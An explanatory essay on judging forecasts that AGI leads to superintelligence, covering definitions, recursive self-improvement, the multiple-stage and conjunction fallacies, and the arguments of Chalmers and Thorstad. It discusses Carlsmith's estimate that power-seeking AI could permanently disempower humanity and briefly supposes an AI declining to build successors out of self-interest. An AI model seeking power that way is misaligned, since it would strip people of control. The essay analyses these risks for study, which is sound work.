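# How much credence forecasts of a transition from AGI to superintelligence deserve

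## What the forecast claims and how confidence in it is stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that far exceeds human ability across virtually all of them. Many forecasts hold that AGI will lead to ASI, perhaps within a few years, because AI that can do the work of AI researchers could help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this process makes progress accelerate sharply, the result is an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001.

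### The chain

The forecast consists of five claims:

1. AGI exists.
2. AI automates AI research, from writing the code to choosing the experiments.
3. Research speeds up as a result.
4. The speed-up lasts through many further gains.
5. The result is superintelligence.

All five steps have to hold, so the forecast cannot be more probable than its least probable step. The steps also need different evidence. For example, evidence that AI is automating research does not establish that research is speeding up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites surveys in which employees of the AI company Anthropic estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast and, seven months later, 4 times as fast. Employees probably overestimate the effect, though their bias could explain away the trend only if it had grown over those months. But a laboratory whose programmers work four times as fast still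 has to wait for its experiments to run. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, add that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

It is harder to know whether a speed-up lasts. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulation by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027. In the model, the answer depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. New ideas get harder to find as research goes on, which lengthens the doublings, but the AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, improves, which shortens them. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, and only research taste improving, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the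 last. In 38 percent of the simulated runs, the doublings get faster.

Progress could also level off short of superintelligence. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems. They expect it to remain hard to predict when progress will plateau and at what level, and they say only that nobody can rule out continued acceleration over the next few years.

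The order of the steps is partly a convention. In the AI Futures Model, the first step is an "automated coder" that can replace a company's whole programming staff. The second is an AI that makes the company's human researchers obsolete, and a system as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task usually comes only after that. A company could therefore automate its own research with an AI that is still poor at much else. Some of the acceleration would then have happened before AGI arrives, making the time from AGI to superintelligence shorter than if the acceleration had started at AGI.

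### How definitions set the length of the last step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, loosely defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this definition, which leaves open which humans, how many of them, and how much counts as "greatly". For their survey of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom used a comparison with individuals, asking about a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions.

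Genewein and colleagues use a much stricter definition. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years make 200,000 person-years, roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field. The ASI should also finish perhaps ten times sooner. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and experts with unlimited tools could in principle build an ASI and give it the problem.

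Definitions of AGI, the starting point of the transition, vary as well. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, so a system that performs at expert level on every task, but no higher, falls between their AGI and their ASI. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the word AGI and uses narrower milestones. It defines ASI as a system that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. A machine could meet that standard, and arguably Bostrom's, and still do worse than a whole research field given ten years.

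Software can be copied perfectly, and Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A developer with one AGI might therefore get some of the way to matching a large organisation by running more copies, provided that there are enough chips and the copies coordinate well. Extra copies help much less if superintelligence means a single mind that outthinks every individual. Because definitions differ, two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen can still give very different probabilities for the step from AGI to superintelligence. A forecast such as "60 percent within three years of AGI" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster defines both AGI and superintelligence.

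### Why AGI may have no arrival date

AI systems are strong in some tasks and weak in others, a pattern that researchers call jaggedness. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 AI had constructed a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They still judge current models "not yet general enough" for AGI. Others have suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) counts Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among them. Her reason is that Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers.

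More testing would not settle this, because the two sides could agree on every test result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites an earlier case in which a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a 2023 model. Critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. The term "human-level" does not help much either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that humans differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed which tasks to compare or how to combine the results.

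Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose replacing the single verdict on whether a system is AGI with a profile of its abilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. The system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education take tests of each faculty, and the profile shows what share of those adults the system beats on each. If a system beat 99 percent of people on nine faculties and 30 percent on the tenth, averaging the results would place it far above the ordinary adult, but a rule that it must pass the median on all ten would not count it as AGI. Under that rule, the date of AGI would depend entirely on how long the weakest faculty takes to catch up.

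A system that passes the strict rule will already be far beyond humans at most things, so AGI comes late and the remaining distance to superintelligence is short. A looser rule means that AGI comes early, perhaps has come already, and leaves a longer last step. Sarma and colleagues note that progress toward AGI is also hard to measure, because a system ahead of humans in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contain.

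Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on how AGI is defined. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even if forecasters agree on a definition, AGI may first exist inside the company that built it, where outsiders cannot see it.

### Credence, mode, median and baseline

A *credence* is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Someone who is 80 percent sure that human-level AI will one day exist has a credence of 0.8 that it will.

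A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely superintelligence would then be. The median answers were 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty. Those figures don't measure how likely human-level AI is. A person who accepts the 75 percent and holds the credence of 0.8 just mentioned should give a 60 percent probability to human-level AI arriving and superintelligence following within thirty years.

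The *mode* is the single most likely date, and the *median* is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, a 7 percent chance for each of the next ten years, and a 15 percent chance of arriving later or never. Her mode is 2027, although she thinks it 85 percent likely that AGI will not arrive that year, and her median is the end of 2032. AGI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but may arrive very late.

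Newspapers have overlooked such differences. The year in the title of AI 2027 was near the mode of its writers' forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several articles that compared that mode with the date the group's new model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ noticeably even from the median of many simulated runs. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with the new median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland's median was 2031 when the scenario came out.

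A *baseline forecast* is the future people plan for by default, while a *scenario* is a possible future that need not be the most probable one. A finance ministry uses a baseline when it budgets for 2 percent growth and a scenario when it checks that budget against a banking crisis. Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat AGI forecasts as scenarios, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely. People can also have reasons other than probability for choosing which future to work on. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Broad Timelines* gave "maybe 25%" to full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. Part of the case for concentrating on the early dates was that work aimed at them has more leverage.

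### Four questions that get mixed up

People who ask how likely superintelligence is may want to know whether it will follow AGI at all, how soon after AGI it will arrive, by what date it will arrive, or whether it will arrive if nobody deliberately slows development. An answer to one of these questions is often a poor guide to the others.

Asking when human-level AI will arrive can hide doubts about whether it will arrive at all. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which it would be 90 percent likely, 28 respondents, about one in six, ticked "never". They left these answers out of the averages, so the median of 2075 reflects only the respondents who named a year.

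The time between human-level AI and superintelligence is called *takeoff*. In Bostrom's scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed of takeoff is separate from the date of AGI. In the AI Futures Model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, but Kokotajlo doubts that link because if AGI comes late, enormous stocks of chips will have piled up by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. A forecaster could also expect AGI in two years, followed by a decade of bottlenecks. Calendar dates are the least stable part of the forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the first months of 2026.

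Some forecasts also assume that nothing will slow progress down. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose, when estimating the date of human-level AI, that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents had to decide for themselves whether an international ban on large training runs would count as such a disruption. Sarma and colleagues likewise assume for most of their analysis that present investment and scaling continue.

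A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown has to be adjusted for the chance of one before it can be read as a forecast of what will happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of superintelligence by some date is 60 percent without a slowdown and 20 percent with one, and that a slowdown has a 30 percent chance of happening. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60 plus 0.3 × 20, or 48 percent, rather than 60. The two conditional figures are more useful to a government than the overall one, because whether a slowdown happens is partly the government's own decision.

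### Bets without a track record

An insurer can use records of many houses to estimate that one in 500 will burn this year. Forecasters have no such records for the transition from AGI to superintelligence, because it has never happened. Even AGI, as Sarma and colleagues observe, is a one-time event with no resolved forecasts to score. Forecasters can measure related things, such as how fast computing power has grown or how long earlier technologies took to spread, but their forecasts then depend mostly on their judgement of which of these resembles the transition.

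The percentages in this field are personal betting judgements. A credence of 60 percent means, roughly, that the person would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Such numbers are not arbitrary, because they have to be consistent with each other and change with the evidence. The person's record on other questions is also some evidence of their reliability, though skill at short, well-defined questions may not carry over to this one.

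A probability taken from a simulation can look like a measured frequency even when it depends on the forecaster's judgement. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, 43 percent of the runs with Lifland's settings went from automated coder to ASI in under three years. This is a frequency of simulated runs, and the group says that only some of the inputs rest on data while the rest are "intuitive guesses". Lifland then raised the figure to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. These reasons are sensible, but the 60 percent is still Lifland's opinion, and another careful person could have stayed at 43 percent or gone lower.

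Genewein and colleagues doubt that a central estimate is much use to decision-makers here, because small errors in a growth rate compound into enormous differences within a few years. Sarma and colleagues treat AGI forecasting as a case of *deep uncertainty*, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. They therefore want planners to prepare for a range of futures without first settling on one probability.

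## Multiplying the steps: an election forecast of 2015 and the dispute about long chains

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a chain of steps by estimating a probability for each step and multiplying them. They disagree about how well this works, and much of their dispute goes back to an election forecast made in 2015.

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the gathering of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best an even chance at each. Six even chances multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent.

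By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75 percent. Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied a chance of at most 25 percent.

Trump's victory does not by itself make 2 percent a bad estimate, because events with a 2 percent chance happen one time in fifty. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence of a mistake, since it concerns what Silver should have expected once the early stages had gone Trump's way. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver had raised his estimate to 12 or 13 percent in early January, before anyone had voted. Four remaining stages at 50 percent each would have given 6 percent. The polling analyst Sam Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, still thought Silver had changed his view slowly and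 grudgingly, and suspected that dislike of Trump had made the evidence easier to dismiss.

According to Morris, Silver said he had used no statistical model and had turned "subjective odds" into percentages. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, and the data were too thin for a model. In hindsight he thought he should have started at 10 to 12 percent, a claim that Wang (2016) discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Six stages at 69 percent each would have produced a figure in that range.

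### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, used the case in 2016 to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. Yudkowsky thinks people can get a small number for almost any outcome this way, including outcomes that then happen.

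Yudkowsky mainly objects that the later probabilities have to be conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. A forecaster in August 2015 estimating how well Trump will gather delegates the following spring is likely to picture the Trump of August 2015, a novelty candidate who will probably fade. But Trump reaches that stage only if he survives months of scrutiny and the early votes, and a candidate who has done that is probably stronger than he looked. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through one.

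People also tend to choose moderate numbers, especially if they have read about overconfidence. The market price in late March implied about 90 percent for one of Trump's remaining stages and 80 percent for the other, estimates that would have sounded reckless without a market price to support them. A forecaster who never goes above 80 percent can make any outcome look improbable by listing enough stages, and a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to list more.

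Finally, the outcome may not need every stage on the list. Trump gathered enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so the endgame on Silver's list never took place. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case, but he had often seen others wrongly assume that every stage was necessary. He advised against forecasting by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages at all.

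### In defence of multiplying

The advice goes further than the faults justify. For three events, the *product rule* is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and it extends to any number of events. The rule is a theorem, and it holds however strongly the events depend on one another. If the product is too low, then either one of the inputs is too low or the outcome can happen without one of the steps.

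Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death so that a later civilisation can revive them) would work. Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For instance, he had thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived person on a computer would be too expensive, because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He granted that it is really hard to reason as if one had already seen the earlier steps happen. He had also corrected his first version, in which the many "other" ways to fail added up to 75 percent.

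Kaufman still recommends the method. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete each step toward a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can observe thousands of customers at each step, while nobody has observed an AI company going from AGI to superintelligence. A comment quoted under Yudkowsky's text is more relevant. In it, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions down this way "all the time". That is one person's memory, but Yudkowsky's case against the method consists of two examples he picked himself, and neither side has counted how often the method goes wrong.

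### Detailed stories seem too probable

People who judge a whole story at once often make the opposite mistake, the *conjunction fallacy*, which is to judge a story more probable with an added detail than without it. The longer story cannot be more probable, because whenever it comes true, the shorter one does too.

In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether forecasters make the mistake of rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone. Their subjects were 115 participants in a forecasting congress held in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the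 answers was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events together. Students made the same mistake when they gave 2.2 percent to a deadly flood in North America and 3.1 percent to a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the result to the causal link between the two events. An invasion would be a good reason to break off relations, so people think of how probable the break would be after an invasion, and this higher probability raises their estimate that both will happen. They warn that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination but can be highly misleading as the main tool for assessing probabilities. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, also report that people often overestimate the probability of joint events. Yudkowsky had himself applied this lesson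 to predictions about technology in his earlier essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

A scenario like AI 2027, in which each milestone helps to bring about the next, is open to this error. A reader who finds every transition plausible may end up more confident in the whole story than she would have been in its ending alone. People who commit Yudkowsky's fallacy multiply cautious guesses and tend to end up with a probability that is too low. Knowing how a forecaster arrived at a number therefore helps a reader decide whether to raise or lower it.

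### Steps that share a cause

A chain's probability depends heavily on differences in each step's probability that people can barely feel. If each of six steps has a conditional probability of 80 percent, the chain has a probability of 26 percent. At 90 percent per step it is 53 percent, and at 95 percent it is 74 percent.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a shared cause. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and that within each world six steps succeed or fail independently. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95 in the favourable world and 0.5 in the unfavourable one. The probability that all six succeed is then the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.5⁶, or about 38 percent.

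A forecaster who does not know which world she is in should give the first step 72.5 percent, halfway between 95 and 50. If she uses the same figure for all six steps, she gets 15 percent, less than half the right answer. Her mistake is to forget that each success is evidence of being in the favourable world:

| Step | Probability of the favourable world before this step | Probability that this step succeeds |
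|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 66% | 79% |
| 3 | 78% | 85% |
| 4 | 87% | 89% |
| 5 | 93% | 92% |
| 6 | 96% | 93% |

Multiplying the last column gives the correct 38 percent. The evidence supports 93 percent for the sixth step after five successes, although that figure would have sounded overconfident at the start. Silver's stages probably had a similar structure, because if Trump was a much better campaigner than he seemed, that would have helped him at every stage.

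Dependence between steps can also make the whole chain less probable, so it is not in itself a reason to raise an estimate. If AI begins to automate AI research, governments may become alarmed and restrict it, or the early gains may use up the easiest ideas. Success at an early step would then make a later one less probable, and a forecaster who ignored this would give too high an estimate.

### Arguments from many routes

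Some arguments for superintelligence rely on there being several routes to it. Genewein and colleagues, for example, describe four. Suppose that each of four routes has a 30 percent chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 76 percent. If they all succeed or all fail together, that chance is only 30 percent, the same as for a single route.

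Real routes usually lie somewhere in between. For example, all four might need a steady supply of better chips. If that supply has a 50 percent chance of lasting, and each route would then have an independent 60 percent chance of working, each route still has a 30 percent chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is now 49 percent, and adding more routes could never raise it above 50 percent.

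This kind of argument is open to a reverse multiple-stage objection. Slightly high figures for many routes make the outcome look too probable, just as slightly low figures for many steps make a chain look too improbable. If the four independent routes deserved 10 percent each instead of 30, the total would fall from 76 to 34 percent. People seldom do this calculation in public. More often they call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the reader to assume the total must be high. The objection fails if the separate estimates are sound and take account of what the routes share.

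### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the method to AI. The report, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose control to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. That is a different outcome from superintelligence, but the estimate has the same form. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises hold:

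| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
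| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent.

Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's criticism and discussed the biases it describes. He also pointed out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. Catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so their product is a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. A version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, also gave about 5 percent, but this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six. When he used low and high estimates for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10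 percent, depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he later thought should be about 4.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, objected to the form of Carlsmith's argument. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them. Soares also thought that if the first few steps came true as described, whoever had described them probably understood the subject, so the later steps should get very high probabilities.

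Carlsmith had tried restating the premises positively, to find the chance that things go well. Soares replied that this did not solve the problem, because in that version humanity still survives if any one premise fails. As a real counterpart, he wrote a chain in which survival requires three things: humanity has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers address it seriously and competently. A cautious person might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. The same caution can therefore lead a forecaster to put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent or 77.5 percent, depending on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps.

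Carlsmith answered that humanity could survive even if not all three of those conditions held. He also thinks that some claims do require many things to happen, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. In his view, an argument should be divided where the real uncertainties are, and a hidden factor that drives several steps should become a premise of its own. For Silver's forecast, that premise would have been that Trump was a really effective campaigner. Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism and was considering a change to his fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and total disempowerment might be more closely connected than his numbers reflected.

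The number of steps explains little of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares gave the premises of the three-premise version 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent, and his quick numbers for the six-premise version came to 69 percent. Changing the format moved his answer by 8 points, while he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart. They differed most on the last of the three premises, that dangerous systems, once in use, would lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it 20 percent and Soares 95. Soares could say that the 20 percent came from excessive caution, but he would need to support that with arguments about how societies respond to warnings and how fast AI improves, because the arithmetic can't settle it.

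### Averaging an uncertain chain

Forecasters also disagree about how to combine several estimates for a whole chain. In the example with two worlds, the chain has a probability of 74 percent in one world and 1.6 percent in the other, and the arithmetic mean is 38 percent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. They convert each probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not), multiply the two odds, take the square root, and convert the result back into a probability. This gives 17 percent.

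If the two figures describe equally likely worlds, the arithmetic mean is correct. A ticket that pays a dollar if the chain succeeds is worth 38 cents on average, but someone who used the geometric mean would refuse to buy it for 25 cents.

The geometric mean is easier to defend when the figures are the opinions of several people who are about equally well informed. If three experts give 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean is 3.7 percent. It would barely change if the most sceptical expert said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, although that is a far stronger claim. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 1 percent, and would fall to about 0.1 percent. Its defenders consider it a good default for pooling such forecasts, but others dispute this, and an expert who gives one in a million may just be overconfident.

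Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves is harder to justify. If a coin is equally likely to have a 99 percent or a 1 percent chance of landing heads, this method gives about 10 percent for heads and 10 percent for tails, which add up to 20 percent instead of 100.

An average also doesn't show how the estimates are spread. One forecaster might say 38 percent because she thinks the chain will either probably succeed or almost certainly fail, depending on which scenario is real. She has good reason to look for evidence of which it is, and more to gain from looking than a forecaster who would say roughly 38 percent in any scenario she can imagine.

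### Rules for reading a chain

These rules apply to any forecast made of steps, including the one that leads from AGI to superintelligence.

1. Check that each probability assumes the earlier steps. Whether a speed-up in AI research would last is a question about a company that has already automated its research and is getting results faster, so doubts about today's laboratories may no longer apply.
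2. Ask whether the outcome needs every step. Human researchers might eventually build superintelligence without much help from AI. The product of the five steps is the probability of getting there through automated research, and the total probability of superintelligence is at least as high.
3. Look for causes that several steps share, and give them their own probabilities. Continued investment, for instance, would help with automating research and with keeping up the pace afterwards.
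4. Break down the opposite outcome too. A forecaster who lists what must go right for superintelligence to arrive should also list what must happen for progress to stall below it, and see whether the two answers add up to 100 percent.
5. Try other plausible numbers. With five steps, 80 percent each gives 33 percent and 95 percent each gives 77 percent, so someone who cannot tell which figure the steps deserve should report that range.

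## Chalmers's argument from human-level AI to superintelligence, and Thorstad's objections

The best-known philosophical argument for superintelligence is a short chain of inferences that began with the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything else. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the condition he added, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

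Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but his argument doesn't specify when it would arrive, how large each improvement would be, or how long the improvements would continue.

### The three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument in explicit premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The comparison is with one person, so an AI++ need not outperform a large organisation. The premises are:

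1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will exist "before too long". He qualifies each line of the argument with "absent defeaters", which means roughly that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but chose the cautious reading. His credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", and he would have been surprised to see it by 2040. He did not state a credence in the other two premises or in superintelligence itself.

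Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the second argument. Even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, anyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. The first premise matters less to the dispute now that some people count commercial models as AGI.

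The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain simulation is not obviously extendible, since a better simulation is only a more faithful copy. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. A small improvement is enough for this premise, because the system only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

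Chalmers argues for the third premise by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, then, unless something intervenes, AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and enough steps add up to superintelligence. Chalmers expects the steps to be quick because these systems would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

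The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition rules this out, since every increase is at least δ. He is right about the logic, but McDermott's worry then applies to the assumption that every system can build a successor that improves on it by at least δ.

### Does each gain produce an equal gain?

To support that supposition, Chalmers needs the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. Under this thesis, a system 10 percent more intelligent than its creator should be able to build something 10 percent more intelligent than anything its creator could have built.

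The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. Chalmers suggests that a hundredfold increase might count as superintelligence, which would take 49 generations at 10 percent per generation. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if the first gain is 10 percent and later gains shrink.

| Percentage gain in each generation | Level after 50 generations | Eventual limit |
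|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 percent | 117 times the start | None |
| Falls by a fiftieth each time | 22 times | About 130 times |
| Falls by a twentieth each time | 6 times | 7 times |
| Halves each time | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

The argument therefore still holds if the gains decline slowly, though superintelligence then takes about 144 generations instead of 49. If they decline slightly faster, intelligence levels off at seven times the starting level. The two cases would be hard to tell apart early on, because the gain in the fifth generation would be 9.2 percent with the slower decline and 8.1 percent with the faster one.

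Chalmers offers little evidence about which case is real. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have been enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example does not connect intelligence with design ability. Both criticisms seem right. The Turing example makes it plausible that gains can be more than proportionate for a while, but the argument works only if they stay near proportionate for dozens of generations.

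Chalmers's argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. He admits that if it works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. He requires a scale that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence, but those judgements hardly settle whether one mind is 10 percent more intelligent than another. He also shows that the argument can do without the word "intelligence". It only requires that some ability, such as programming, helps to make systems with more of that ability, and that other abilities people care about increase with it. Thorstad accepted this point in a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, in the episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, and said that doubts about the concept of intelligence don't eliminate the worry.

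### What "absent defeaters" concedes

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds:

- *Structural obstacles* prevent an ability from building on itself. Humans might be near the upper limit of intelligence or unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink.
- *Correlation obstacles* keep the growth narrow. Programming ability might explode without much improvement in science or in making peace.
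- *Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters. Someone or something could build a more intelligent successor, but does not.

Defeaters include wars, other disasters and shortages of energy or money. People might also choose not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might conclude that a successor is not in its interests. Chalmers considered these motivational defeaters the most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. When he discussed a government ban at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would build AI+ first.

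Chalmers's written definition of a "defeater" doesn't cover the case where each generation's gains shrink to nothing. If that happens, his argument has failed. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, read the term more broadly. He wrote in an article carried by the think tank IEET that "absent defeaters" means absent anything that may get in the way, which would make the conclusion almost empty.

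The qualification still makes the forecast much weaker. Chalmers counts resource limits among the defeaters, though he says the line between lacking resources and lacking ability is blurry. If progress stopped because developers ran out of chips or electricity, the conditional argument could be correct even though superintelligence did not arrive.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if all its premises are, but the conclusion can be improbable even when each premise is probable. If a reader gives each of the three premises a conditional probability of 80 percent, absent defeaters, the product is 51 percent. A 30 percent chance that a defeater blocks the process within the period in question lowers it to 36 percent, so this reader should think that superintelligence probably won't arrive by this route in that period.

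Chalmers doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. A ban that lasted twenty years would make little difference to a claim about centuries, but it would falsify a forecast of superintelligence within three years of AGI. People who use his argument to support the shorter forecast therefore have to count many more events as defeaters than he did.

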